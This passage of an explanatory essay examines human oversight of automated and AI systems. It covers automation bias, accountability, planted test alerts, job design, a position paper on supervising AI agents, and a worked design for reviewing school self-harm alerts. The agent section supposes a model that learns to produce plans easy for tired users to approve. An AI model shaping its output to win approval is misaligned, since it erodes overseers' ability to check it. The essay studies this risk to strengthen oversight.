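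The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias. That fits the wrong diagnoses in this experiment but seems too pessimistic about silent failures. However, the groups had only about a dozen people each, and the test came straight after the training, so nobody knows whether any benefit from the training would last a school term. More checking would not prevent every error, because a fifth of the students who ordered the wrong repair had looked at all the readings that contradicted the aid.

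### Making people answer for accuracy

A supervisor who expects to explain a decision has a reason to look for evidence before making it. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer errors with an automated aid when accountable for their overall performance or decision accuracy. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit among 52 students in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more mistakes than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but students who were accountable for their decisions showed no such difference.

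In *Automation Bias*, however, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots in simulated flights had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this finding came from a later analysis, and careful people may be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots also know that their mistakes can kill people, so an experimenter can add little to their sense of accountability. Many school counsellors probably feel a similar responsibility when handling self-harm alerts.

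Accountability takes time. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, 40 people worked with an AI agent on a resource-management task, and those who expected to justify their strategy were slower. A school should ask teachers for reasons both when they close an alert and when they refer it, because asking only about closed alerts could encourage them to refer everything.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

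Another remedy is meant to prevent anchoring by delaying the machine's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions on 199 people, who had to make their own decision first, wait for the AI's recommendation, or ask to see it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the recommendation and an explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy demanding thought.

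Later research on anchoring among physicians and the public supports having people answer before they see the machine's answer. But people who have committed to an answer may stick to it when the machine is right. Clinicians who diagnosed ear images before seeing the AI's recommendation were usually wrong when they rejected it, but because they all answered first, the study can't show whether doing so made them stubborn.

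Schools can only partly apply this remedy to alerts. A counsellor can read a student's sentence before she sees the category or risk score, but she already knows that the software flagged it. The remedy suits marking better, because a teacher can mark an essay before seeing the software's mark. Doing so loses most of the time the software was meant to save, so a school might ask teachers to do it for one essay in ten.

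### Planting known cases

Many airports deal with rare targets by adding artificial ones. Threat image projection places a recorded image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener finds out at once whether she caught or missed it, and the airport records her detection rate. Many countries require threat image projection, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). At many airports, a screener who falls below a minimum detection rate must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

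The method makes targets more common, gives screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get, and measures their performance. It is better established as a way to measure performance than as a way to stop screeners missing rare targets, a tendency researchers have found hard to reduce. A screener might also catch the planted images of bombs because they look fake. In the 2022 study, screeners rated 600 of these images and judged that about a third had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

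The flaws seem to distort the results only slightly. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested the images on 83 screeners from the airport that supplied them. Threats that lined up badly with the rest of the bag were easier to spot. The researchers estimate that the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% without that clue, instead of 11.7%.

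A planted alert in a school would likewise have to read like something a student might write. Staff would spend time on it that they could have given to a real student, and managers would gain a new way to watch their staff.

### Workload, time on watch and practice without the software

Shorter watches, like those the RAF gave its radar operators, are the obvious remedy for the vigilance decrement. They increase wage costs, and each change of shift brings in somebody who does not yet know what has been happening.

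Shorter monitoring periods would help a person who watches live screens or cameras more than they would help a counsellor who reads occasional alerts. The counsellor is more likely to need time for reading them without other duties. The 1993 flight simulator experiment and the University of Iowa's central review of proctoring alerts both suggest that such time would help.

Regular work without the software is meant to preserve the skills that supervision depends on. The evidence from colonoscopy is indirect and conflicting. Doctors at the Japanese hospital and the Polish centres all did some work without AI, but only the Polish doctors got worse at it. Alternating between work with and without the software may help but not be enough, and whenever the software is better than the person, patients examined without it get a worse examination. Practice on recorded cases would avoid that problem.

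### Why the job itself matters

People may supervise badly because the job is dull, confusing or too big. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with marking experience to oversee an AI system that had marked student tests. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each.

Most participants began by re-marking every answer and comparing their mark with the AI's, but soon concluded that they could not finish this way. Some felt bored, useless or frustrated, but felt responsible enough for the students' grades to say they would be willing to finish the work in their free time. One participant instead looked for students whom the AI might have failed unfairly, and had a better experience than the rest of the group.

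The participants then designed screens that would have made the job easier. Faas and colleagues interpreted the results using a theory of work design, the study of how a job's content and organisation affect the people who do it. They argue that a supervisor needs variety because checking one easy answer after another uses little of her expertise, while a borderline or unusual answer gives her something to work out. She also needs feedback to tell whether her checking achieves anything. A marking system could show her how many students passed because of her corrections, and a school could tell a counsellor what happened to the students she referred.

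A supervisor also needs the power to change what happens, since a person who cannot stop a system has little reason to check whether it should be stopped. She can have this power without correcting every output herself. Some participants left the button for changing a grade out of their designs because it tempted them to go back to marking. One group preferred to have the AI mark the tests again with better instructions. A counsellor who can have the school switch off a faulty category of alert may prevent more mistakes than one who can only close each alert.

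The workshops recorded what a dozen people wanted but did not test whether their designs would help them catch more errors. Some of what they wanted might do harm. Several participants wanted a friendly, human-like AI colleague, which could make them less critical of it. Others wanted to start with the answers the AI was least confident about, which would draw their attention away from mistakes the AI was confident about.

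### Supervising AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues propose many of the same remedies for AI agents in their August 2026 position paper, whose central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". They add that poor oversight could in turn make the AI worse. If a tired user approves any plan that sounds fluent, and the company trains its next model on those approvals, the model could learn to produce plans that are easy to approve, which would encourage users to check even less. They present this feedback loop as a possibility and do not show that it has happened.

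Their proposals ask developers to change the software and employers to change the job. The evidence for them varies greatly:

| Proposal | Who would act | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Have users record their own view before seeing the agent's | Developer | Experiments found less overreliance, but users disliked it |
| Ask questions at risky moments, such as what evidence would change the user's mind | Developer | Little direct evidence, and the word "Verify" had no effect in one of Skitka's experiments |
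| Group related actions together, and ask for approval only when a decision needs human judgement | Developer | Little direct evidence that people then catch more errors |
| Track how long users take to review and how often they disagree | Developer | People who caught hidden defects in AI-written code took longer, but tracking itself is largely untested |
| Track whether users stop asking for information, or whether the agent's style changes as they tire | Developer | New ideas, untested |
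| Plant known errors in the agent's work | Both | A routine measurement at airports, less certain as a way to catch more real threats |
| Train people to evaluate output critically | Employer | Experience of silent failures helped, but doctors who had taken a 20-hour AI course still followed bad advice |
| Have people do the task regularly without the agent | Employer | Conflicting, indirect evidence from colonoscopy |
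| Schedule breaks, rotation and shifts | Employer | Detection falls during long watches, but alerts are a different task |
| Separate reviewers from people who benefit from approval, and drop targets for output | Employer | Little direct evidence |

Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several remedies, and point out that some, such as breaks and planted errors, work even when a supervisor doesn't notice her own decline. They also acknowledge that an employer could use tracking data to judge performance, and that a supervisor who knows her employer measures her review time can leave a window open while she does something else.

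They answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that agents differ from search engines and are changing too fast for people to keep up. The coding-agent experiment gives the objection some support, since participants fixed more of the silent defects in the second round. But they improved after learning which of their solutions were wrong, and many users never find that out.

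Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs can help, but they dispute the objection that these will solve the problem. They argue that users seldom study them closely, that explanations can be wrong or can themselves anchor users' judgement, and that no screen design can make up for too many approvals in one sitting.

The third objection is that well-aligned AI will not need human supervisors. They reply that safety rules require oversight now, and that training an AI on human approval works only if people approve for good reasons. This is a strong reply to anyone who relies on users' ratings to make agents safe, but it is weaker if someone has shown by other means that an agent makes fewer mistakes than its supervisor would introduce.

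### An illustration: alerts at one school

The design below is an illustration that combines remedies researchers have tested separately. No school has tried it as a whole. It is set in a hypothetical secondary school with 1,200 students that uses software to look for signs of self-harm and violence during school hours. At the rate implied by Lightspeed's figures, the school would receive about 550 alerts a year, or three per school day.

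Each alert goes to a counsellor on duty and a trained deputy. If neither opens it within five minutes, it also goes to the deputy head. Teachers receive no alerts, since they would have to read them while running a class. The counsellor first sees the student's words with the surrounding text, and records whether she would act at once, speak to the student that day or close the alert. The screen then shows the software's category, and she makes her final decision. She can close any alert without permission, and can have a phrase removed from the software's list if it keeps causing false alarms.

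The number of alerts she can review in a day is

T / (r + q × f)

where T is the time set aside for alerts, r is the time to read and check one, q is the share that need a conversation with the student, and f is the time that conversation and the follow-up take. Suppose she has 120 minutes, takes 10 minutes to check an alert and spends another 45 minutes on one alert in three. She can then handle 120 / (10 + 15), or 4.8 alerts. The school sets her limit at four.

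Alerts average three a day, but if they arrive independently, more than four will come on nearly one day in five. The deputy takes the extra ones so that none waits until the next day. At one school, the counsellor's two hours a day come to 360 hours over a 180-day school year, or $14,400 at $40 an hour. That is almost as much as the $14,700 that the Lawrence district's new monitoring contract cost.

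At Kenwood, a principal reported an alert that safety staff had already cancelled. To prevent a repeat, each alert has one web page with its current status in large type at the top. Messages to staff contain only a link to that page, because somebody could later act on a picture or quotation without seeing the status. When the counsellor cancels an alert, everyone who received it gets a second message and has to acknowledge it. She phones anyone who has not done so within two minutes. She also phones anybody outside the school who has heard about the alert, starting with the police. Staff check the page before they call the police about an alert, unless they can see the danger for themselves.

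The school runs four checks each term:

- A technician types worrying phrases into a test account on every kind of device and confirms that the alerts arrive.
- A colleague plants 12 alerts about invented students, eight serious and four harmless, on days the counsellor does not know in advance. The system cannot forward them to parents or the police.
- Staff practise a cancellation and time how long it takes to reach everyone.
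- For one week, form tutors write down which students they are worried about before they hear about any alerts.

Eight planted alerts in one term are too few to show how reliably a counsellor catches serious alerts. A counsellor who misses one serious alert in five would still catch all eight about 17% of the time, but she would catch all 24 over three terms less than 1% of the time. The school should therefore judge the results over a full year. If she misses several, she gets more time or training, and nobody uses the results in her appraisal.

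The software logs who opened each alert and what they did. The counsellor adds one line of reasons whether she acts on an alert or closes it, so disagreeing with the software takes no more effort than agreeing. Each term, a counsellor from another school reads 20 alerts chosen at random and makes her own decisions before comparing them with the original decisions. She also asks what happened to the students and looks for patterns, such as staff dismissing alerts about one group more readily than another. Even so, the school would learn little about real messages the software misses, because the technician can test only phrases somebody has thought of.

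### When to abolish the supervisor

Gaube and colleagues accept that human oversight is sometimes not feasible, and they list what to do in those cases as an open question. A school could stop using the software, or it could let the software act alone and accept liability for the harm it causes. Either choice would spare an employee blame for errors she had no real chance of catching.

Dropping the software is better when its alerts seldom tell staff anything new, when false alarms do serious harm, or when the school cannot pay anyone to review the alerts properly. Social Sentinel's client already knew about nearly all the real problems in its alerts, so it would have lost little by dropping the software. A university whose lecturers will not review proctoring flags could hold the exam in a supervised room.

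Monitoring software can still be worth keeping when its supervisor is poor. In Skitka's experiment, students with the aid missed more of the events it did not announce, but they responded correctly to more events overall. When the aid worked properly, they got 83 of 88 events right, compared with 72 for students without it. A school has to compare what the software and its imperfect supervisor catch with what staff would notice unaided. If it drops the software, it may lose alerts like the one that sent Tracy Clements to a student's house in Neosho.

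Letting software act alone works best when its mistakes are small, easy to reverse and obvious to the person they affect. Web filters already act alone. A student who cannot open a harmless page knows at once and can ask for access, so nobody needs to approve every block. The case for leaving out a reviewer is stronger still if the reviewer would reverse more correct decisions than wrong ones. The school would still need someone to hear complaints, as the Dutch grants office did after automating its ordinary decisions.

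Liability would give the school a reason to measure the software's errors and to demand a compensation clause in the vendor's contract. It would also stop the school from excusing a bad system by blaming staff for not catching its mistakes. But a payment comes after the harm, families without lawyers may never claim one, and the money may come out of the school's budget. Liability is therefore a poor substitute for a supervisor where one mistake can do lasting damage. If Omnilert had been able to call the police itself, nobody at Kenwood could have cancelled the alert first.

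Software cannot deal with a self-harm alert alone. It could send the student a helpline number, but an adult would still have to find out what the student meant. If the school in the illustration could afford only half the counsellor's 360 hours, it should limit the software's search to the most urgent messages instead of asking her to read twice as fast. If it could afford none, it should turn the software off and tell parents.
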